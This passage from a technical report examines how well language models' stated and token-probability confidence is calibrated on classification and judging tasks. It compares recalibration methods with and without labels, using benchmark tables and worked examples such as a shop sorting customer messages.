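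Researchers also choose the number attached to each phrase. Cook and Song used five phrases and set them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If they had set "very confident" at 95%, the same answers would have looked much worse calibrated.

The token probabilities are more useful to the shop. If staff check the 500 answers with the lower token probability, they find 230 of the 280 mistakes. If they use the phrases instead, they check the 100 answers at 60% and 400 others chosen at random, and find about 147.

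Labels can also correct the token probabilities. Replacing 99% with 90%, and 90% with 54%, removes the calibration error on these messages, leaves the AUROC at 0.72 and gives a Brier score of 0.169. Replacing the phrases' 80% with 73% gives 0.200, hardly better than the 0.202 the shop would get by assigning 72% to every answer. Cook and Song suggest correcting the probabilities with temperature scaling on a small labelled set, but they did not test it.

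Similar conflicts occur with models that reason before they answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal states. One method had the best AUROC, 0.67, and a different method had the best ECE, 14.8 points.

### Comparison with a commercial classifier

TypeSafe AI sells a classifier called Jev, which returns a probability for each of up to 255 classes. Unlike the general models, Jev was built for classification, using a training method the company calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Cook and Song ran version 1.13.0 on the same five datasets.

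| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.8% | 0.80 | 8.6 points | 0.134 |
| Gemma 4 31B, stated phrase | 80.2% | 0.67 | 10.7 points | 0.140 |
| Gemma 4 31B, token probabilities | 80.2% | 0.78 | 19.0 points | 0.190 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, token probabilities | 75.1% | 0.79 | 5.3 points | 0.142 |

No open model beat Jev on both accuracy and AUROC. Gemma was slightly more accurate than Jev, while Qwen had a similar AUROC and was better calibrated.

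This comparison probably favours the open models. Cook and Song tried about 30 methods on each of the eleven models, and the table shows some of the best combinations, scored on the same data used to choose them. Those combinations would probably do slightly worse on new texts. Jev and the open models may also have been trained on these public datasets.

Qwen had a calibration error of 5.3 points without recalibration, which shows that a general model's raw confidence can be fairly good. But Gemma's token probabilities, scored in a similar way, were 19 points off. Gemma was the more accurate model, and a user without labels would have had no reason to trust it less.

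### Different tasks, different order

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than its token probabilities, the reverse of Cook and Song's result. They had the model classify film reviews into two and five classes, Yahoo! Answers questions by topic, and products by how well they matched shoppers' searches. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66, token probabilities 0.62 and agreement among four samples 0.57. In Cook and Song's tests, the same model's token probabilities reached about 0.77 and its stated confidence 0.70.

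This may be because three of the four datasets were new, or because the token scores came from a simpler formula that did not compare the chosen label with the other possible labels. Either way, a team that relies on a published ranking may pick the wrong method for its task.

Models also use very few different values when they state their confidence. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for deciding which reviews to send to staff. A company that wanted at least 98% accuracy on the reviews the model handled alone would have to send 39.7% of all the reviews to staff. The next lower threshold would send only 23.6%, but accuracy on the rest would be 97.9%.

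Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced this problem by using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Each average weights the possible digits by their probabilities. If the tens digit has an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, its average is 8.8. If the units digit has a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0, its average is 3.5, and the confidence is 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5%. With these finer scores, the company could reach 98% accuracy by sending 28.1% of the reviews to staff. The AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

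This method still needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't return. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking that model for its two best guesses, each with a probability, lowered its ECE from 18.4 to 13.1 points and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71.

### Commercial models and stated confidence

Michael and colleagues tested stated confidence in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The five reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other six were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8B and 70B. Across several sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

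The size and even the direction of the error depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easy science questions. To study this, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which a model learns a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability:

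probability = Σ S(i) × q(i)

The sum runs over the ages within the allowed distance of the guess. S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each answer therefore has a known probability of being right, which a single labelled message cannot provide.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty, but not enough. Reasoning models adjusted it much better, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0 for the others.

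The same model may be overconfident on one shop's messages and underconfident on another's. A shop that deploys it without labels cannot tell which is true of its own messages, because it does not know how accurate the model is on them.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These are divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, words at given places in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that it was right. The last column of the table, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows the Brier score the model would get if it gave that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

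| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7 points | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 7.6 points | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 9.1 points | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 8.3 points | 0.133 | 0.208 |
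| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 7.8 points | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 points | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 points | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 points | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 points | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 18.8 points | 0.227 | 0.239 |
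| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 points | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper stresses that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. That comparison is harsh, because a random guesser's results are easy to predict. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly worse than the score in the last column, which is for a system with the same confidence in every answer. The stated confidence of the best models was very informative.

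However, the questions made this easier, because a quarter of them were unanswerable by design and a model could gain a lot by recognising them and stating 25% confidence. A shop's messages rarely divide so clearly into cases that are certain and cases where a model can only guess.

Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so the stronger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released since may be better calibrated still. But a model's release date is a poor predictor of its calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models tested and had the worst calibration of all.

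Results were worse on questions about the future than on ConfidenceBench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi whose outcomes became known only after the models' training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2) were all overconfident. These models are also older than the current leaders.

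### What a hundred labels add

Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, measured how many labelled examples it takes to correct a language model's confidence on a task. Working at Amazon, they took Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and trained it further on millions of product classifications. They then gave it 12 new yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a product was a SIM card, and corrected its token probabilities separately for each task.

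| Labels per task | Average calibration error, best method |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

With ten labels, the confidence got worse, because a function fitted to so few examples mostly captures noise. With a hundred labels, the error fell by 46%, while temperature scaling alone reduced it only to about 5.8 points. The better method could also shift the scores towards "yes" or "no", which suggests that the model was biased towards one answer as well as being over- or underconfident overall.

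The choice of examples mattered less. With 100 labels, the error was 4.2 points when the researchers chose examples at random and 3.8 when they favoured examples whose raw scores seemed least reliable.

### Sending doubtful queries to a larger model

Better confidence can also save money by letting a company use a small model for easy queries and a larger one for hard ones. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested this on 75,000 labelled searches from a system for managing photographs, where the models had to extract details such as the camera and lens from each search. Although this is not quite classification, the same methods apply because a complete answer is either right or wrong.

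The small model had 4 billion parameters and took 47.2 milliseconds per search. The large one had 12 billion and took 142.3 milliseconds, about three times as long. Kotte does not name either model, but both are far smaller than the leading commercial models. The small model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, was 0.847, and the large model's was 0.932.

Kotte first calculated the small model's uncertainty from its token probabilities:

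uncertainty = 1 − average of (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each step. Isotonic regression on 22,500 labelled searches turned this uncertainty into a probability that the answer was wrong. The system passed a search to the large model if that probability was above a threshold. Kotte used another 15,000 labelled searches to choose the cheapest threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.91.

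The argument for a single threshold compares gain with cost. If the small model's answer is wrong with probability e and the large model is right with probability A, passing the search on raises the chance of a right answer by

gain = A − (1 − e)

With A at 93%, moving a search with an e of 30% to the large model gains 23 points. Moving one with an e of 5% loses 2 points, because the small model is more likely to be right. Each move adds the same cost, so the cheapest way to reach a target is to move the searches with the highest e first and stop when the target is met.

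The argument needs three assumptions: the large model costs more, the error probabilities are calibrated, and the large model is equally accurate no matter which searches it receives. The third assumption is the most doubtful, since searches that are hard for a small model may also be hard for a large one. It nearly held here, as the large model scored 0.928 on the searches it received and 0.932 on all of them.

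On the remaining 37,500 searches, Kotte reports a cost 31% below that of using the large model for everything. This figure counts only the large model's time for the searches passed on, although the small model has already run on them. The reported costs imply that about 53% of searches went to the large model. The average search then took 47.2 + 0.535 × 142.3, or about 123 milliseconds, and the true saving was about 13%. In general,

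saving = share kept by the small model − (small model's cost ÷ large model's cost)

The small model kept 46.5% of searches and cost 33% as much as the large one, so the saving was 13%. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the saving would be about 37%. The company also gives up some quality, since the large model alone would have scored 0.932 instead of 0.91.

Kotte credits the saving to calibration, but a threshold on the raw uncertainty could have sent almost exactly the same searches to the large model, because isotonic regression keeps the searches in the same order, apart from ties. The labels were still essential for choosing the threshold, as they were with the Bureau's injury codes. The fitted probabilities become useful when prices or targets change, since they show how much accuracy would be gained by sending each further search to the large model. Kotte also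 reports that fitting cut the ECE from 12 to 3 points, but measured this on the searches used for the fit, so the error on new searches may be higher.

### When training on labels still pays

A company with 75,000 labels could also train a classifier on them. Cook and Song cite evidence from 2024 that small models trained on a task often beat larger ones working from instructions, though they say the gap is shrinking. They see instructions as most useful when labels are expensive or when the classes change often, because a trained classifier must be retrained after every change.

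Training on the task can also produce good confidence estimates without later correction. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether two records described the same product, song, company or publication. Its ECE was between 0.4 and 5.5 points before any correction, and temperature scaling lowered it by up to 24%.

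Those figures are not directly comparable with the 15 to 25 points in Cook and Song's tests. Most pairs of records did not match, so the task was easier than choosing among 151 classes. On the song data, RoBERTa learned from only 321 labelled pairs and had an ECE of about 4 points. The test had 109 pairs, however, so chance alone could produce an error of that size.

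## Calibrating without labels from the task: what was tried and what it achieved

Labels are often slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to correct a model's confidence without labels from the task. Some methods cut calibration error by half or more in tests. But each method relies on an assumption about the task that researchers cannot check with unlabelled data alone.

### Two shops with the same messages

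Suppose two shops use the same language model, with the same instructions, to sort messages about late parcels. The messages read alike, and the model labels them all "delivery" with the same token probabilities. At the first shop, the delivery team deals with most late parcels, so the model is right 75% of the time. The second shop refunds most of them, so the model is right only 25% of the time.

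A method that uses only the messages and the model's scores gets the same information from both shops, so it must give both the same confidence. A confidence of 75% is correct for the first shop and 50 points too high for the second. A confidence of 50% is 25 points off for each, and any other number is further off for one of them. Labels from a third shop don't help, because they are the same whichever of the two shops is using the method. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this argument to prove that labels from one task and unlabelled data from another cannot guarantee calibration on the unlabelled task.

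Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a similar result for accuracy. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often each input occurs with each label on an old task, and exactly how often each input occurs on a new one. To work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new task, the analyst must still make assumptions strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy and finding the best classifier are, in general, equally hard.

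These proofs allow for methods that work on many real tasks, since most pairs of tasks probably conflict less than the two shops do. But a method that uses no labels from the task has to make an assumption that rules out one of the shops.

### Two assumptions and two answers

Garg and colleagues discuss two common assumptions that are strong enough to make up for the lack of labels from the task. Under "covariate shift", the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input belongs to a class stays the same. The new inputs must also be of kinds that occurred in the old data. Under "label shift", the share of each class changes but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

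The two assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Suppose a shop has labelled 1,000 messages, and its software flags any message containing the word "broken" as urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "broken" | 160 | 80 |
| Does not contain "broken" | 40 | 720 |

The software is wrong on 120 of these messages, or 12%. A few months later, "broken" appears in 45% of messages instead of 24%, and nobody has labelled the new ones.

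Under covariate shift, two thirds of the messages with "broken" are still urgent. The error rate is 45% × 1/3 for false alarms plus 55% × 40/760 for misses, or 17.9%. Under label shift, "broken" still appears in 80% of urgent messages and 10% of the others. It can appear in 45% of all messages only if half of them are now urgent, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. The error rate is then 15%, and 89% of flagged messages are urgent, compared with 67% under covariate shift.

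Covariate shift would be the right assumption if the shop had started selling more fragile goods and breakages were as likely to be urgent as before. Label shift would fit if a faulty batch had caused more emergencies and customers described them in the usual words. The unlabelled messages could look the same in both cases, so the shop would need outside knowledge or new labels to choose between 67% and 89%.

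Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 12% of its labelled messages. The method finds the confidence below which 12% of those messages fall, say 70%. If 20% of the new messages fall below 70%, the method estimates a 20% error rate for them. In tests on image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would still give the same estimate for both shops with the late parcels.

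An earlier attempt shows how such estimates can fail without warning. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, first estimated accuracy by counting an image as correctly classified if the network's confidence was above 70%. On three sets of everyday photographs, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. But when they tested a network trained on handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, the estimate was 10% and the true accuracy was 25%.

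Deng and Zheng also fitted a line that predicts accuracy from how much a set of images differs from the training images. To fit and check it, they made 3,000 distorted copies of a labelled set of digits and 1,600 of a labelled set of photographs. The line gave a good estimate for the house numbers, 26%, but for one set of everyday photographs it gave 80% when the true accuracy was 93%. They needed the true labels to find out that each method did well where the other did badly.

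### Reusing a correction from another task

A company that has labels for one task might use them to fit a correction, then apply it to a second task. Afrin and Shihab tested this with language models acting as judges of other models' answers. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The eight tasks included maths problems, reading comprehension, programming and summaries, with 40 answers per task.

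For each pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from the first task and tested it on 24 answers from the second. The other 16 answers from the second task served as a small labelled sample for comparison. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 transfers. Five more judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176. A transfer counted as harmful if the correction worsened the Brier score on the second task.

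The next table gives results for the first 448 transfers. Without any correction, the average Brier score was 0.414.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Harm rate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | 0.34 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | 0.13 | 0.267 |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other tasks | 0.17 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the same task | 0.12 | 0.278 |
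| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same task | 0.09 | 0.243 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between harm rates of 0.34 and 0.09, but the two results differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Using labels from the right task instead of another task lowers the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling. The 0.09 is 6 of the 64 combinations of judge and task, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.24. With the second set of answers, the harm rate was 0.24 for Platt scaling on labels from another task and 0.05 for temperature scaling on 16 labels.

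Platt scaling probably transfers badly because it also fits the accuracy on the first task. If 23 of the 24 labelled answers are correct, the fitted curve may be almost flat and give every answer a confidence near 95%, which is about 45 points too high on a task where half the answers are wrong. About a fifth of the fitted curves were nearly flat. Temperature scaling can only move scores towards or away from 50%, so it mostly corrects a judge's overconfidence, which may be present on many tasks.

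The average Brier scores also show how poor the raw scores were. Assigning every answer 50% confidence gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 and needs no labels. Temperature scaling with 16 labels did only slightly better, although it kept the judges' ranking of the answers, which a constant 50% would lose. For these judges, most of the improvement came from removing extreme confidence.

Using labels from the right task mattered more for stronger judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from another task made their scores worse in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling on 16 labels from the same task lowered the average to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling from another task raised it to 0.284, while 16 labels from the same task lowered it to 0.180. A correction from another task probably does more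 damage when the raw scores are already fairly good, though the study tested only one commercial model, on eight tasks.

The experiment has other limits. With only 40 answers per task, the result of any one transfer is mostly noise. Most of the judges were small models, and very small models wrote the answers. For the summaries and the questions about common misconceptions, the labels only roughly measured correctness. A summary counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference text, and a small language model decided the 65% of cases that were borderline. A strict rule based on wording alone agreed with those labels on only 32.5% of the summaries.

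Afrin and Shihab also tried corrections based on covariate shift and label shift. For covariate shift, they gave more weight to labelled examples that resembled the new task. This lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 on artificial data designed to meet the assumption. It made no difference on the real tasks, because hardly any examples from one task usually resembled those in another. The correction for label shift also worked when its assumption was true, but it was harmful in 49% of the real transfers.

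### Warning signs that also need labels

Comparing the model's accuracy on the two tasks gave little indication of whether a transfer would be bad. In the main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. With the second set of answers, it was 0.09.

Calibration can be very poor even when the accuracy gap is zero. Suppose half of a judge's scores are 25% and half are 75%, and on the first task both scores match the actual accuracy. On the second task, answers with a score of 25% are right 75% of the time, and answers with a score of 75% are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are right on each task, so the gap is zero, but every score on the second task is off by 50 percentage points. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the second task, and the team could use those labels to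 fit a correction instead.

Afrin and Shihab turned the accuracy gap into a formal test, which they call a certificate. It starts from the fact that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a model's average confidence is 95% and it is right 80% of the time, its calibration error must be at least 15 points. The certificate works out a lower limit of this kind from the accuracy gap, then subtracts a margin for sampling error:

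margin = 6 × √( ln(560) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of labels from each task, and 560 comes from testing six corrections at once with 95% confidence. With 16 labels, the margin is 267 points, which is larger than any possible gap, so the certificate can never reject a correction. With 1,024 labels, the margin is still 33 points, so the certificate can reject a correction for having an error above 10 points only if the observed mismatch is more than 43. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13% of the corrections whose error really was above 10 points, so passing the test is no evidence that a correction is safe.

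A borrowed score can also work for most systems and fail for a few. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that predicts from an AI agent's first steps on a software task whether the agent will succeed. Calibration error typically differed by only 2 to 4 points between two agents that were not in the program's training data. But the program's predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points, and its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11. These errors persisted when Cao changed which other agents the program was trained on. Identifying these two cases required records of how the runs ended.

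### Confidence from the base model

A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. It is usually less accurate than the tuned model but often better calibrated, so its confidence can partly replace labels if it is reliable on the task.

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence closest to the base model's, using only questions that both models answer the same way. Where the answers differ, the base model's confidence underestimates the tuned model's accuracy, so including those questions would make the tuned model underconfident.

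*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions between a tuned model and its base model. Suppose the tuned model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%, while the base model gives 50% every time. If the base model is calibrated, the event happens in half of all cases, so the tuned model's probabilities are too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here raises the probabilities to 20% and 80%.

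This change lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%. But if the base model is wrong and the event happens in 40% of cases, the same change raises the Brier score by 0.01. The method avoids the impossibility proof by assuming that the base model is calibrated on the task. When both models' probabilities could be right at once, the method changes nothing, because no change is certain to help.

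Kong and colleagues tested three open models with about 8 billion parameters. The table gives ECE in percentage points on MMLU-Redux (exam questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions). The temperature scaling in the table used 1,531 labels for MMLU-Redux and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA.

| Model and questions | Base | Tuned | Temperature scaling with labels | Luo and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
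|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 3.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 2.1 | 25.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 6.1 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 3.6 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 13.5 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 5.7 |

Kong and colleagues' method reduced ECE by more than 40% in every row, and in three of the six its ECE was lower than that of temperature scaling with labels. This is strong evidence that correction without labels can work, but the size of the gain was hard to predict. Llama's base model was the best calibrated of the three, yet the method helped Llama least. Kong and colleagues suggest that this base model had low confidence in many answers and so gave little information. Luo and colleagues' method did well on Llama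 but hardly helped Ministral on CommonsenseQA.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the same model. *DiCal* (2026) reports that a later method, which uses the base model, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on the MMLU exam questions from 10.8 to 2.9 points, compared with 7.8 for Luo and colleagues' method. Kong and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found an ECE of 26.1 points before correction and 3.6 after Luo and colleagues' method. They had the tuned model reason before it answered, which may explain much of the difference.

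A company can use labels to check whether the base model is better calibrated on its task. Kong and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed for the base model to have the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of random samples. The average was between 48 and 197 in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, Ministral on CommonsenseQA, the average was 750, probably because the two versions differed by only a few points.

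These label counts are small, but a company would need only about as many to fit a correction directly. In Hovsepian and colleagues' tests at Amazon, 100 labels per task cut calibration error by 46%. The check is also only a comparison, so a base model can pass it and still be poorly calibrated, as Ministral's was on CommonsenseQA. And the method needs the base model's probabilities, so it doesn't work for a commercial model whose provider keeps the base version private.

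### A few labels in the prompt

Companies often put a few labelled examples in a model's instructions to make it more accurate. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, use the same examples to correct the model's confidence. They do this with CalibFormer, a small network with about 610,000 parameters.

As a language model processes the examples in order, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels for each one before reaching the correct label. CalibFormer uses these probabilities, and whether the model's top choice was right each time, to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the new message is right. If the model gave 95% to a wrong label on three of eight examples, CalibFormer would probably lower its estimate for the new message. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested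 it on other models and tasks without retraining.

The table shows average ECE, in percentage points, when the examples in the prompt are chosen at random. The temperature scaling column shows the better of two versions fitted to those examples.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
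| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The tests on Gemini used four tasks, with five, six or eight examples in each prompt. When the examples resembled the new input, CalibFormer reduced Gemini's ECE from 10.2 to 4.0 points. CalibFormer still needs labels from the task, but only those in the prompt. Ordinary temperature scaling on the same examples achieved about 70% of the improvement. The rest came from what CalibFormer had learned about overconfidence on other tasks.

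Dhar and colleagues also used more than eight labels in total, because they chose new examples for each input from a larger labelled set. Unlucky choices therefore partly averaged out. A shop that puts the same eight examples in every prompt would apply the same correction, good or bad, to all its messages. CalibFormer can also slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On a set of Amazon reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 4.9 to 5.4 points.

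As a rough guide, a few labels are more likely to help when a model's calibration error is large. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 16 labelled messages will differ from 80% by about 8 points on average. A correction fitted to those labels can therefore remove most of a 30-point error but may well make a 5-point error worse. This may be why 16 labels helped Afrin and Shihab's judges, whose raw ECE averaged 39 points, while ten labels worsened the calibration of Hovsepian and colleagues' model, which started at 7 points.

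### Training a model on its own answers

Test-time calibration learning trains the model itself on unlabelled questions from the new task. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each question 32 times and state its confidence each time. If 24 of the 32 answers are "42", the training treats "42" as correct and rewards the model for stating 75% confidence in it.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight sets of maths problems and factual questions. ECE fell by 71% on average, and accuracy rose on nearly every set. On one set of maths problems, Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 15.5 to 2.9 points. Factual questions were harder, and on several sets ECE remained between 20 and 40 points.

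Training without labels can calibrate a model better than labels from a different task. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B that had been trained on labelled maths problems to state its confidence. It was well calibrated on other maths problems, but its ECE was 73 points on factual questions that people had typed into Google. Training on its own answers to those questions, without labels, reduced its ECE to 29 points.

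The method assumes that the agreement among a model's answers matches its chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in their training target is at most twice the average gap between the two, but measuring that gap requires labels. If the most common answer is wrong, training can also reinforce the mistake. Rewarding that answer makes it more common and raises the target confidence, until all 32 answers are the same wrong one with a confidence near 100%. To slow this down, Zhang and colleagues base the targets mainly on the model's earlier answers.

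Agreement is probably a weaker guide in classification. Wrong answers to a maths problem tend to scatter over many numbers, so 24 matching answers are good evidence. With two or three classes, a model can easily give the same wrong label every time. In Cook and Song's classification tests, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of only 0.57.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) bases its training target on P(True) instead. A model tends to call any answer true, so the method compares the probability of "True" the model gives its own answer with the probabilities it gives several alternatives. Training the model's stated confidence towards the result cut ECE by 56% to 78% on four small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, ECE fell from 17.0 to 5.0 points.

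Labels probably helped make this possible. Hedna and colleagues chose the four models because the adjusted P(True) was better calibrated than stated confidence in all of them, which they could know only from labelled questions. After preliminary runs, they set the adjustment's temperature to 0.7 for one model, 1.5 for two and 3.0 for the fourth. A company with a different model would need labels to find out whether P(True) was a good target and which temperature to use.

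### Finding out whether a correction helped

A company without labels has some reasonable options. If it can access a better calibrated base model, it can use Kong and colleagues' method or a similar one. If its model is badly overconfident, a temperature fitted on other tasks will probably help. Training a model on its own answers is promising for questions with many possible answers. CalibFormer suits a company that has a few labelled examples.

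The evidence for all these methods comes from tasks that the researchers had labels for. A company cannot assume the same gain on its own task, since even the successful methods gave very different results on different models. But checking a correction may take fewer labels than measuring calibration in detail.

Suppose a shop's model gives every message a confidence of 95%, and a method that uses no labels lowers this to 80%. The correction improves the Brier score if the model's true accuracy is below 87.5%, halfway between the two numbers, and worsens it if accuracy is above that. If the shop labels 100 random messages and finds 80 sorted correctly, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 71% to 87%, which is just enough to show that the correction helped. If it labels only 16 and finds 13 sorted correctly, the interval runs from 57% to 93%, and the correction could have helped or hurt.

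## Language models as judges: estimating a system's error rate with few human labels

A person can check in seconds whether a message belongs with the delivery team. Checking a written reply, a summary or a computer program takes much longer, so companies often have a second language model judge whether each output is correct. They then report the share of outputs marked correct as the system's accuracy. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such evaluations either assume the judge's verdicts are correct or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several differently worded prompts.

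A judge is a classifier with two classes, so it has a sensitivity and a specificity. The company can estimate both from human labels and use these estimates to correct the reported accuracy. However, the corrected figure is sometimes less precise than one based on the same human labels alone.

### How a judge distorts the pass rate

Suppose the shop uses a language model to write replies to customers, and a judge grades 100,000 of them. The judge passes 90% of the correct replies (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones (its specificity). If 80% of the replies are correct, the judge passes 80% × 90% + 20% × 30% = 78%. In general,

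p = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

where p is the pass rate, a the true accuracy, s the sensitivity and t the specificity.

The pass rate of 78% is close to the truth only because two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The judge wrongly rejects 8% of all replies and wrongly passes 6%. This judge's pass rate is too high when accuracy is below 75% and too low when accuracy is above it. If accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, the pass rate would rise from 60% to 87%, a gain of 27 points instead of 45.

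As with wrong human labels, grading more replies only narrows the interval around the wrong number. With 100,000 verdicts, a pass rate of 60% has a margin of error of 0.3 points but is 10 points from the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this same judge on 1,000 outputs at a time. For most levels of system accuracy, the interval around the pass rate almost never contained the true value.

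### The Rogan-Gladen correction

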